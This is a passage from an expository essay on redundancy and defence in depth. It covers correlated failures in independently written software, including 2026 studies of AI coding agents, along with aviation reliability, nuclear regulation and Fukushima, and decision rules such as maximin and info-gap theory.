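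The programmers were students, the longest program ran to about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other applications. But inexperience does not fully explain the shared faults, because the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also had several faults in common with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The study had concluded only that several versions may still be better than one, but not by as much as multiplying their failure probabilities implies.

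Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents (systems that write and test programs on their own) running on 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs, where 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

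Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle will hold them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. They show an ambiguity for a few faults, but this one looks more like bad geometry, similar to the students' mistakes.

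They also tested every possible trio of programs by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of all the failures by single programs, and any two good ones will outvote it. Voting reduced failures threefold. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, the average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

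*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. A vote among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote among five achieved 44 per cent. The share fell below 30 per cent when all the programs came from the same model, so mixing models helped, but the failures were still far from independent.

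### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

People who never speak to each other can still fail together because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, expressed this in a simple model. Imagine everyone who might write a certain program, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose version would fail on input *x*. A version picked at random fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions picked separately both fail on input *x* with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, therefore,

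P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it cannot be negative. So two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee use two coins to illustrate how shared conditions can make outcomes dependent. Under one of two equally likely conditions, each coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing tails, and under the other, each has a 60 per cent chance. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails in 25 per cent of throws. The real figure is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², or 26 per cent. It is higher because both coins are always thrown under the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

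With rare failures the effect is much larger. Suppose 99 inputs in 100 cause nobody any trouble, and a tenth of all programmers get the remaining one wrong. A single version fails once in 1,000 inputs, and two fail together once in 10,000, as the pumps did when a tenth of their failures were shared. But three versions fail together only once in 100,000, whereas the third pump was almost useless. A power cut stops every electric pump, while each programmer has only a one-in-ten chance of getting the hard input wrong. Whether a third barrier is worth adding thus depends on whether the shared cause is certain to make it fail or merely likely to, and the failure record of two barriers may not be enough to tell which.

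Systems that rely on a majority vote need more versions than they would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want the majority to be wrong on fewer than one in a billion. With independent failures, five versions would be enough, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen. They had to invent the pattern of difficulty across inputs, since nobody had measured one. The model also implies that if more than half of all programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

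In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions made by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the same mathematics for AI systems that write and check software, and gives the joint probability as a product plus a correction:

P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

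The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. It is negative if one method copes well where the other struggles, and both then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if the second coin has the opposite bias, with a 60 per cent chance of tails when the first has 40 and a 40 per cent chance when the first has 60, two tails come up in 24 per cent of throws instead of 26.

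Under forced diversity, a manager requires teams to use different methods instead of hoping that they will. This reduces shared failures only if different problems are hard for different methods. When AI agents wrote programs in different languages, the choice of language made little difference because the difficulty lay in the geometry. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. AI safety techniques may share weaknesses in the same way.

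Engineers can also give each component different information to work with. Some aircraft measure their altitude by air pressure, by radar and by satellite, and bad weather that misleads one instrument may not affect the others. But violent shaking or damp could still damage all of them. Downer gives the similar example of a 20-pound swan, which would strain any engine designed to swallow birds of up to 4 pounds, however much the engines differ. Even identical programs can be less likely to fail together if they run in slightly different circumstances. Littlewood and colleagues mention a commercial system in which two computers ran the same software slightly out of step. It survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many faults appear only when a computer is in some unusual state, and the two were rarely in that state at the same time.

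### Three hydraulic systems and one engine

The FAA requires that a safety-critical system on an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, notes that a test of that length would take more than 114,000 years, and even this would be too short to confirm the failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 4,600 or so trials without a failure are needed for 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials. At the same ratio, equal confidence in a rate of one failure per billion hours would require about 4.6 billion hours of running without a failure, or half a million years.

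Manufacturers avoid the problem by testing parts to a lower standard and multiplying their failure probabilities. If three systems fail independently, each in one hour out of a thousand, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. Redundancy is therefore a way of demonstrating reliability as well as achieving it, and Downer thinks the trouble starts when it is used for demonstration. To check that the systems are independent, engineers would have to run them together and count how often they fail together, which would again require a test of half a million years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA came to the same conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. At the reliability that aircraft need, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

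United Airlines Flight 232 lost all three of its hydraulic systems to a single engine failure. The DC-10 used these systems to move its control surfaces. Each had its own fluid reservoir and backup pumps, with power sources of different designs. The industry regarded the loss of all three as impossible and did not train pilots for it. In July 1989 the tail engine exploded, and fragments cut the lines of all three systems. The two wing engines still gave plenty of thrust, but the crew could steer only by varying the power between them. They attempted a landing and saved some of the 285 passengers.

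The hydraulic systems may well have been as independent of each other as their designers believed, but multiplying their failure probabilities left out the engine, which was not part of the hydraulics. The chance of losing all three systems this way was the chance that an engine would burst, times the chance that its fragments would reach all three lines, and better pumps would not have changed either number. Unlike the volcanic ash, this danger had been foreseen. The manufacturer had designed the aircraft to resist flying fragments but had overestimated the protection. To trust the product of three probabilities, engineers would have to know how every other part of the aircraft might fail and what it might hit, and Downer argues that nobody can list all such combinations, let alone calculate their probabilities.

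### Why airliners are so reliable anyway

Airliners don't fail much more often than regulators calculate, although Downer acknowledges that his argument implies they should. On figures from the 1990s, someone who took a random flight every day would have had to fly for 19,000 years before the risk of dying in a crash passed 50 per cent. Manufacturers build thousands of nearly identical aircraft and airlines fly them almost constantly, so these figures come from experience rather than from multiplying probabilities.

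Downer's explanation is that regulators rely on how earlier aircraft have performed, although their paperwork suggests that they depend on the calculation. They check that a new aircraft differs only slightly from earlier ones and expect it to do about as well. This works because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large savings in fuel.

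The industry is also unusually persistent in investigating its failures, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years to find the cause. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the fuselage at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had missed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since, and because their designs change so little, the lesson still applies to each new model.

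Downer uses Concorde as a test case because it shared so little with earlier airliners. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and a cruising speed more than twice that of any airliner today. Only 14 entered service, and in 27 years they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in the crash near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional aircraft. One accident is weak evidence for any exact rate. But at the risk implied by the 19,000-year figure, 50,000 flights would have had roughly a 1 per cent chance or less of including a fatal crash, so bad luck is not a very convincing explanation.

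Redundancy is still useful in aircraft, and Downer calls it indispensable. Spare engines and duplicate controls save aircraft when parts fail in the ways that engineers expect. The industry has learned how often parts fail in other ways from hundreds of millions of flights and many accidents. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to provide such a record, so their regulators have to rely much more on the calculation.

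## Defence in depth in nuclear safety, and how much of it is enough

American nuclear engineers planned for the failure of their barriers before they could calculate how likely it was. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). It estimated that the worst possible accident at a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause 7 billion dollars of property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC judged such an accident extremely unlikely but had not properly calculated its probability.

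The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on barriers. It wrote that even if the reactor core were destroyed, the public would be safe "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". These were presumably the steel vessel that holds the core and the containment building, which is strong, nearly leak-tight and surrounds the vessel. Drouin's *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* treats this statement as central to what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done ever since.

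By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission's deputy director of regulation, Clifford Beck, was describing three lines of defence to Congress. Good design and construction should prevent accidents, safety systems should stop a mishap from growing into a major accident, and further systems should confine any radioactive material that escaped. After part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, engineers added plans for accidents in which whole safety systems fail, and for protecting people outside the plant. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), brought all this together in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually cited as INSAG-10.

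### Five levels

INSAG-10 has five levels, and each begins where the one before has failed.

| Level | Task | Main means | What has already gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good construction, trained staff | Nothing |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Automatic controls, alarms, inspections | Something has failed despite good design |
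| 3 | Keep an accident foreseen in the design from damaging the core | Emergency cooling, accident procedures | The controls have not stopped the fault, or a cooling pipe has broken |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident and protect the containment | Improvised cooling, filtered vents, trained crisis teams | Safety systems have failed, or the event is worse than the designers assumed |
| 5 | Reduce radiation doses outside the plant | Sheltering, evacuation, food controls | A large amount of radioactive material has escaped |

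The first four levels protect a set of physical barriers. In a typical water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel material, the metal tubes around it, the cooling circuit and the containment. An overheated core can destroy the barriers one after another, so most of the work at these levels is controlling the reaction and keeping the fuel cool.

The IAEA group gives priority to prevention, since equipment behaves most predictably under normal conditions. It also says that a plant may not keep running without one element of its defences just because it has others, and that its owner may not use plans for level 4 to excuse a poor design. Dropping the evacuation plans would be inconsistent with defence in depth, even if engineers expect the first four levels to work.

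Defence in depth depends on the levels being independent, and INSAG-10 admits two kinds of exception. If the reactor vessel suddenly burst, there might be no independent level left to cope with it, so engineers have to compensate with better materials, regular inspections and larger safety margins. Fires, floods and earthquakes are the other exception, because they can cause an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. INSAG-10 recommends taking special precautions against these hazards and keeping duplicate systems physically apart.

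Independent levels also make a plant easier to analyse. If there are several, each needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check from experience. Aircraft manufacturers reason in the same way about their hydraulic systems. The weakness in both cases is that experience with individual levels or systems provides little evidence about how often they fail together. INSAG-10 lists common causes, software, some kinds of human error and external hazards among the factors that are difficult to quantify. The IAEA still used the five levels in its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

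### Two readings of one principle

Regulators can always ask for another barrier, so they need a way to decide when there are enough. In May 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, complained to the commission's chairman about "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth". In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the ACRS listed changes that regulators had delayed on defence-in-depth grounds, although risk analysis seemed to support them. For example, regulators had been reluctant to set new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes because the tubes are one of the barriers.

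Defence in depth was easy to appeal to because nobody had settled what it meant. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, reviewed NRC documents from the 1950s onwards and found that writers had defined the term to suit their purpose. Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues (1999), whose paper ACRS attached to its letter, reduced the disagreement to two schools of thought.

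A structuralist assumes that any barrier might fail and requires another one behind it. A reactor must therefore have a containment and an evacuation plan, even if everyone thinks they are very unlikely to be needed. Structuralists never rely on prevention alone, and they require a reasonable balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects.

Rationalists begin with risk analysis. Regulators set numerical limits, such as a maximum frequency of core damage, and analysts calculate whether the plant meets them. Engineers then consider how far the calculation might be wrong and add barriers to make up for the uncertainty. Rationalists consider a barrier a waste of money if it neither lowers the calculated risk nor offsets a gap in the calculation.

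American regulation had traditionally been structuralist, and Sorensen and colleagues agreed that this had served the industry well. But it had sometimes imposed needless costs and missed dangers. In 1975 a large government study, one of the first to analyse reactors as whole systems, identified an accident that engineers had overlooked. If the valves between the reactor's high-pressure cooling circuit and a low-pressure pipe fail, the pipe can burst outside the containment. The reactor then loses its cooling water, and radioactive material can bypass the containment and escape. Asking what happens if the containment fails does not reveal this accident, because it can happen while the containment is intact.

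The two schools differ less in practice than this suggests. Both try to cope with uncertainty, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that neither has a reliable test for how much defence in depth is enough. In the end, knowledgeable people discuss the risks and agree on what to require.

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise that applied the structuralist view to the plant as a whole and the rationalist view to its details. Regulators would require both prevention and containment, and set separate targets for each. At the level of detail, engineers would add barriers only where the risk analysis was uncertain or incomplete. Sorensen and colleagues called this the pragmatic option, and expected the rationalist view to prevail once risk analysis could deal with most of what matters.

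### Once in 10,000 years

ACRS illustrated the compromise with numbers. Suppose a reactor's core suffers damage once in 10,000 years of operation, or 10⁻⁴ a year, and the containment then fails in half of such cases. Both happen together at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year

or once in 20,000 years. Yet the NRC's guidance set a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year for large early releases of radioactive material, which is five times lower. ACRS nevertheless treated the figures as compatible. It cited an NRC study of five American plants, which showed that a containment of this quality was generally good enough to meet the goal for prompt deaths from radiation.

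ACRS did not explain the gap, but the likely reason is that the limit excludes most containment failures. A containment may leak only a little, or it may fail so late that people nearby have had time to leave. The figures agree if no more than a fifth of the failures are both large and early:

10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁵ a year

A year later the committee used a stricter figure in *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* (ACRS and ACNW, 2000), a joint letter with the committee on nuclear waste. If the containment fails in only a tenth of cases, the plant meets the limit even if every failure is large and early.

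The limit on releases does not by itself guarantee any balance between prevention and containment. A plant with no containment would meet it if its core suffered damage only once in 100,000 years. ACRS acknowledged that a consistent rationalist might accept such a plant, whereas the compromise would still require a containment. The limit is also a proxy for early deaths only. A release too late to cause early deaths can still make a large area uninhabitable, and ACRS asked for additional limits on contaminated land and total deaths.

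The ACRS proposal also included a limit on uncertainty. Suppose the limit on the average rate is 10 large early releases in a million years, and two plants both just meet it. For the first, the analysts are confident that the true rate is close to 10. For the second, they think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 91, or about nine times the limit. Under the proposal, the second plant's owner would have to improve the containment, for example, or bring the average down. The regulator would allow more uncertainty the further the average lay below the limit.

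Someone who cares only about the expected number of releases will object that the two plants are equally safe. ACRS would probably answer that the calculated spread covers only part of the uncertainty. It proposed setting the limit low enough to leave room for the uncertainties that analysts cannot calculate, much as a safety factor leaves room for unknown loads. But leaving a danger out of a model does not widen the calculated spread, and can make the result look more certain than if the danger were included. ACRS admitted that setting such limits would take considerable judgement.

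ACRS did not try to set a numerical limit for some dangers. To estimate how often a fire will destroy the cables of several duplicate systems, analysts multiply the recorded rate of fires by the fraction large enough to do damage, and by the fraction of those that start where they could damage the cables. Both fractions are subjective estimates, so ACRS would require strict controls and regular inspections wherever such cables run close together. The analyses left out smoke altogether, and ACRS suggested barriers to stop it from spreading and to protect sensitive equipment. Nobody could calculate how much these measures would reduce the risk, so a plant would have enough protection once it had done what the regulator prescribed.

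### The flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut all external power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, so the defences worked as intended at first. A tsunami some 14 to 15 metres high arrived about 50 minutes later. Reactors 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the owner, Tepco, had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres.

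The water reached almost everything that was meant to keep those reactors cool. The seawater pumps stood by the shore, and most of the generators and many of the switchboards that distributed their power were in basements. The flood also disabled the backup batteries of reactors 1 and 2. The plant had some diversity, since two of the generators were cooled by air instead of seawater and stood above the flood in a separate building, but their switchboards flooded, which made them useless. In the beta-factor model, the flood was a shared cause that defeated nearly every copy. Another air-cooled generator, at reactor 6, survived with its switchboard, and the operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6.

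The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi melted. The IAEA's director general concluded in a 2015 report on the accident that the flood had challenged the first three levels of defence at the same time. Level 4, which covers the management of severe accidents, was badly prepared. Staff connected car batteries to their instruments and pumped in seawater with fire engines, but too late to save the cores. Hydrogen explosions wrecked hoses and cables that staff had laid to help the neighbouring reactors.

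Some barriers still limited the harm. The containments leaked, but they held back much of the radioactive material, and the release was far smaller than at Chernobyl in 1986. The wind also happened to carry most of the released material out to sea. Evacuation and food controls kept people's doses low. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it knew of no harm to residents' health directly due to radiation.

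Level 5 also had serious failures. The local emergency centre, about 5 kilometres from the plant, had no filters against radioactive dust, and its staff had to abandon it. According to the Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry, about 60 hospital patients had died by the end of March from complications of the evacuation.

That commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and that Tepco and the regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. Tepco had estimated in a 2008 trial calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it had not strengthened the plant in response. A separate government inquiry criticised the lack of preparation for severe accidents caused by tsunamis. The IAEA's director general blamed a widespread belief in Japan that the plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable.

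Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud of EDF, which runs France's reactors, write in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017) that Fukushima confirmed the merits of defence in depth. That claim is too generous. The containments and the evacuation did reduce the harm, even though nobody had planned for this particular accident. But at reactors 1 to 4, three of the five levels together offered little more protection against a flood than a single level would have.

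The Fukushima accident showed a failure to apply defence in depth as INSAG-10 describes it, but did not refute the principle. Fifteen years earlier, the IAEA group had warned that a flood could both cause an accident and disable the response to it, and had given a severe flood as an example of the extremely unlikely events that level 4 should cover. Neither structuralists nor rationalists have a sure way to prevent such failures. A structuralist who checks one barrier at a time can overlook a wave that reaches them all. A rationalist needs a probability for the wave, and Tepco did not act on the evidence it had. At Onagawa, a plant closer to the epicentre, the wave was about 13 metres high, but the reactors stood on slightly higher ground and shut down safely.

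### The American rule of 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any type. Developers may choose it instead of the older rules, which prescribe many specific barriers for water-cooled reactors. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, risk analysis was "largely complementary" under the older rules but under Part 53 is central to decisions such as which equipment counts as important for safety.

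The section on defence in depth in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) draws on both the rationalist and structuralist schools. It requires defence in depth "to compensate for uncertainties in the analysis", which is a rationalist reason. It also sets a structuralist condition that applicants may not base their safety case exclusively on "a single engineered design feature, human action, or programmatic control", "no matter how robust" it is. Even a designer with an almost perfect barrier therefore needs another measure behind it.

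The condition covers everything from common faults to very rare accidents, except for a set of standard accidents that applicants analyse separately under cautious assumptions. For the same range of events, a plant must also meet overall risk targets that the NRC accepts. A plant therefore needs both a second layer and good results in the risk analysis.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, wanted the section deleted. Two other commenters objected that the ban on relying on one measure would apply even if an applicant had already dealt with the uncertainty. The NRC (2026) kept the ban. It explained that the older rules build defence in depth into their detailed requirements, while Part 53 gives designers so much freedom that they could otherwise propose to prevent accidents without limiting their effects, or the reverse. It did add the word "exclusively" to the proposed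 text. The NRC said this brought the text into line with its original explanation, but the change also makes clear that an applicant may rely mainly on one measure.

Designers may also rely on natural properties of a reactor, such as the tendency of the nuclear reaction to slow as the fuel heats up. They have to show by analysis, tests or operating experience that these properties work as claimed.

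Part 53's test of adequacy is circular, whereas the ACRS compromise was only partly so. Applicants must use a probabilistic risk analysis, or another systematic evaluation of risk, to judge whether their defence in depth is adequate. But the purpose of defence in depth is to make up for what such an analysis gets wrong or leaves out. An analyst who has overlooked a flood will also overlook it when checking whether the barriers are sufficient. The ban on relying on a single measure gives some protection, because it applies whatever the analysis shows. But Fukushima had many measures, and counting them would not have revealed that the same wave could reach most of them. The Code of Federal Regulations does define the layers as "independent and redundant", so how well the rule protects against such shared causes depends largely on how hard the NRC looks for them.

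The rule sets a minimum of two layers but no maximum, and it does not specify how strong the second must be. It requires only that defence in depth be "appropriate", which leaves the NRC to decide for each design. In 2000, ACRS and ACNW had written that how good each measure should be is largely a value judgement and therefore a matter of policy.

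## Choosing how much protection to buy without a probability

Nobody can afford every possible barrier. American nuclear regulators decide case by case how much protection is enough, and the argument for putting lifeboats on an unsinkable ship works only because lifeboats are cheap. Someone choosing between one barrier and three without probabilities needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, but they give different answers even in very simple cases.

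### One table, several answers

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant can build zero, one or three barriers against a leak. Nobody knows how likely a leak is, but engineers can estimate the total loss in each case, including the price of the barriers, in millions of dollars.

| | No leak | Small leak | Large leak | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barriers | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
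| One barrier | 10 | 15 | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| Three barriers | 30 | 32 | 35 | 35 | 30 |

An owner who follows the maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is three barriers, with a worst loss of 35.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss that any option would have given in that scenario. One barrier has regrets of 10 million, 0 and 25 million, so its largest is 25 million. Three barriers have a largest regret of 30 million, because without a leak the owner has spent that much for nothing. Minimax regret therefore picks one barrier.

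Both rules are meant for cautious people, but maximin limits the largest possible loss, while minimax regret limits how much worse a choice can turn out than the best alternative. Each has a drawback. Under maximin, only the worst case counts. If one barrier limited the loss from a large leak to 36 million instead of 60, the rule would still select three barriers, which cost 20 million more if nothing leaks and would save only 1 million in a large leak. John von Neumann devised maximin for games against an opponent who is trying to win, and Abraham Wald later extended it to decisions whose outcomes depend on nature rather than on an opponent.

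Minimax regret can change its recommendation when somebody adds an option that the owner will not choose. Suppose a special barrier costs 20 million, stops large leaks completely and does nothing about small ones, giving losses of 20, 60 and 20. Its largest regret is 45, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret of the single ordinary barrier to 40, so the rule now recommends three barriers, whose largest regret is 30.

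If the owner treats the scenarios as equally likely, the best choice depends on how the scenarios are divided. With three scenarios, the averages are about 47, 28 and 32 million, so one barrier has the lowest average. If the owner splits large leaks into those by day and those by night, and treats all four scenarios as equally likely, the averages become 60, 36 and 33 million, and three barriers have the lowest. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this way of filling in missing probabilities essentially arbitrary.

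The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested ranking options by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes, with the weight on the worst outcome reflecting how pessimistic the chooser is. Under this rule, an owner builds no barriers if that weight is below 0.2, one barrier if it is between 0.2 and about 0.44, and three if it is higher.

### How wrong can the first guess be?

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND, an American research institute, for problems with far more than three scenarios. Analysts run a plan through a computer model of many possible futures, often thousands, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plan to cope with those conditions, test it again, and show decision makers the trade-offs of each version. Jebari sees a close similarity to safety engineering, since in both, people accept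 somewhat worse results under expected conditions in return for less harm when the assumptions fail.

Analysts who use this method still have to decide what counts as failure. If the plant's owner cannot afford to lose more than 40 million, three barriers pass the test in every scenario, while the other options pass in only two. If the limit is 20 million, three barriers fail the test in every scenario because they cost too much, and one barrier does best.

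Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess and asks how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable. The robustness of a design *d* is

ĥ(d) = the largest h for which r(d, u) ≥ r꜀ for every u within distance h of ũ

Here *u* is the uncertain quantity, ũ is the best guess at it, r(d, u) is how well design d performs, and r꜀ is the worst acceptable performance. The rule is to choose the design with the greatest robustness, which requires neither a probability nor a limit on how wrong the guess might be.

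Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, works out the formula for a beam of length L that rests on a support at each end. Engineers expect a load of φ̃ on each metre, but the true load may differ from that by up to h at any point. The worst case within that range is the heaviest load along the whole beam. It bends the beam most at the middle, where the bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends it, is (φ̃ + h)L²/8. The beam breaks if this exceeds a critical value M, so

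ĥ = 8M/L² − φ̃

A beam 4 metres long with a critical moment of 4,000 newton-metres can carry up to 2,000 newtons per metre along its whole length. If the expected load is 1,000 newtons per metre, the beam's robustness is the difference, 1,000 newtons per metre. For this beam, robustness is the same as a safety margin and corresponds to a safety factor of 2. A beam half as strong would carry exactly the expected load and have no robustness. Ben-Haim concludes more generally that nobody can count on getting the predicted result, because the smallest error in the wrong direction will spoil it, and that the more people demand of a design, the less error it can tolerate.

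Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, adds that in many situations, though not all, the more robust option is also the more likely to succeed, even though nobody has calculated a probability. In the simplest case, people choose between a familiar technology whose results they know for certain and a promising but uncertain new one. If the familiar one meets their needs, it is sure to succeed. Otherwise it is sure to fail, and the new one is at least as likely to succeed.

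The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has attacked info-gap theory for years, including in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012). The main complaint is that the theory searches only around the first guess, even though under severe uncertainty that guess may be badly wrong and there is no reason to think the truth lies near it. In *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022), Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness is a version of maximin, since it takes the worst case within each distance from the guess. Sniedovich adds that other fields have long used the same measure, called the "radius of stability", to study small disturbances.

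Two imaginary bridges show how a local search can mislead. Engineers expect the wind to shake each bridge 10 times a minute. The first survives only rates from 6 to 14, while the second collapses only at rates between 12 and 13. Info-gap theory measures robustness as the distance from the expected rate to the nearest failure, which is 4 for the first bridge and 2 for the second, so the first ranks higher. But if the engineers have little idea how the wind will behave, most people would rather cross the second.

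Ben-Haim replies that Sniedovich misses the point. He argues that maximin needs a meaningful worst case, and that when nobody can set a limit on the error, it is still useful to know how much error a design can tolerate. If that amount is large, people can be confident over a wide range and not just near the guess. This is a good answer for the beam, where a heavier load is always worse, so a beam that holds one load will hold any lighter one. It doesn't help with the bridges. Analysts also have to judge whether a given robustness is large, which is hard to do without some idea of how wrong such guesses tend to be. For a hazard that nobody has thought of, there is no first guess.

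"Robust" can therefore refer to several different rules. For the chemical plant, maximin leads to three barriers and minimax regret leads to one, while robust decision making and info-gap theory can lead to either, depending on the loss the owner will accept. An engineer who calls a plan robust should say which rule it satisfies and what result would count as failure.

### Precaution against catastrophe

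The precautionary principle, in its strong form, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost more than 200 million dollars a year and might save over 100 lives a year or as few as six. But spending on that scale makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy, so on some estimates the limit could also cause as many as 30 deaths. The principle therefore prohibits both the old limit and the new one. It also prohibits both using nuclear power, because of possible accidents, and giving it up, because the alternative may be coal.

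*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even at a low probability. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. The first two reasons would apply even if everyone knew the probabilities, so only the third supports a special rule for uncertainty.

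Limiting the principle to catastrophes removes much of the paralysis, since ordinary harms no longer justify a ban. But if both options could end in catastrophe, as some people believe is the case with nuclear power and climate change, the principle doesn't help choose between them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin for a narrower set of cases, using conditions from John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about what the risky option might gain, and its worst outcome is unacceptable. In his example, one option brings either 100 dollars or being shot, and the other brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the shooting is, the extra 50 dollars is not worth the risk.

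Sunstein's main objection is that real precautions are seldom so cheap. A society might face dozens of possible catastrophes of unknown probability and dozens of lesser disasters, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on preventing the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for the disasters that are very likely to happen.

Sunstein proposes a rough comparison of costs and benefits without probabilities. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternative, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Three barriers cost the plant's owner 20 million more than one if nothing leaks and 17 million more after a small leak, but save 25 million after a large one. The case for three barriers is weak if the firm could absorb any of these losses, but much stronger if losing 60 million would bankrupt it and losing 35 million would not. Sunstein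 admits that in the hardest cases no simple rule works and somebody has to judge.

The plant's owner may also be able to postpone part of the decision. For irreversible harms of unknown size or likelihood, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an option to prevent the harm later. The owner could build one barrier now and leave room for two more. This works only if the owner will have time to build them once the danger becomes clearer.

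### Which mere possibilities deserve a response

All these rules start from an existing list of scenarios. But people can imagine almost any action leading to disaster, so they also need a way to decide which scenarios belong on the list.

*Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (Hansson 1996) proposed criteria for choosing protection without a probability, and *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) added detail in a discussion of nanotechnology. Hansson does not dismiss mere possibilities. If a visitor to an arms factory playfully puts a newly made pistol to their head, it is sensible to warn them that it might be loaded, although there is no reason to think it is. Tiny devices that carry drugs through the body might prove poisonous after years of use, but it is less sensible to stop research on them for that reason, because they might also cure diseases better than existing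 treatments.

Hansson's criteria amount to five questions:

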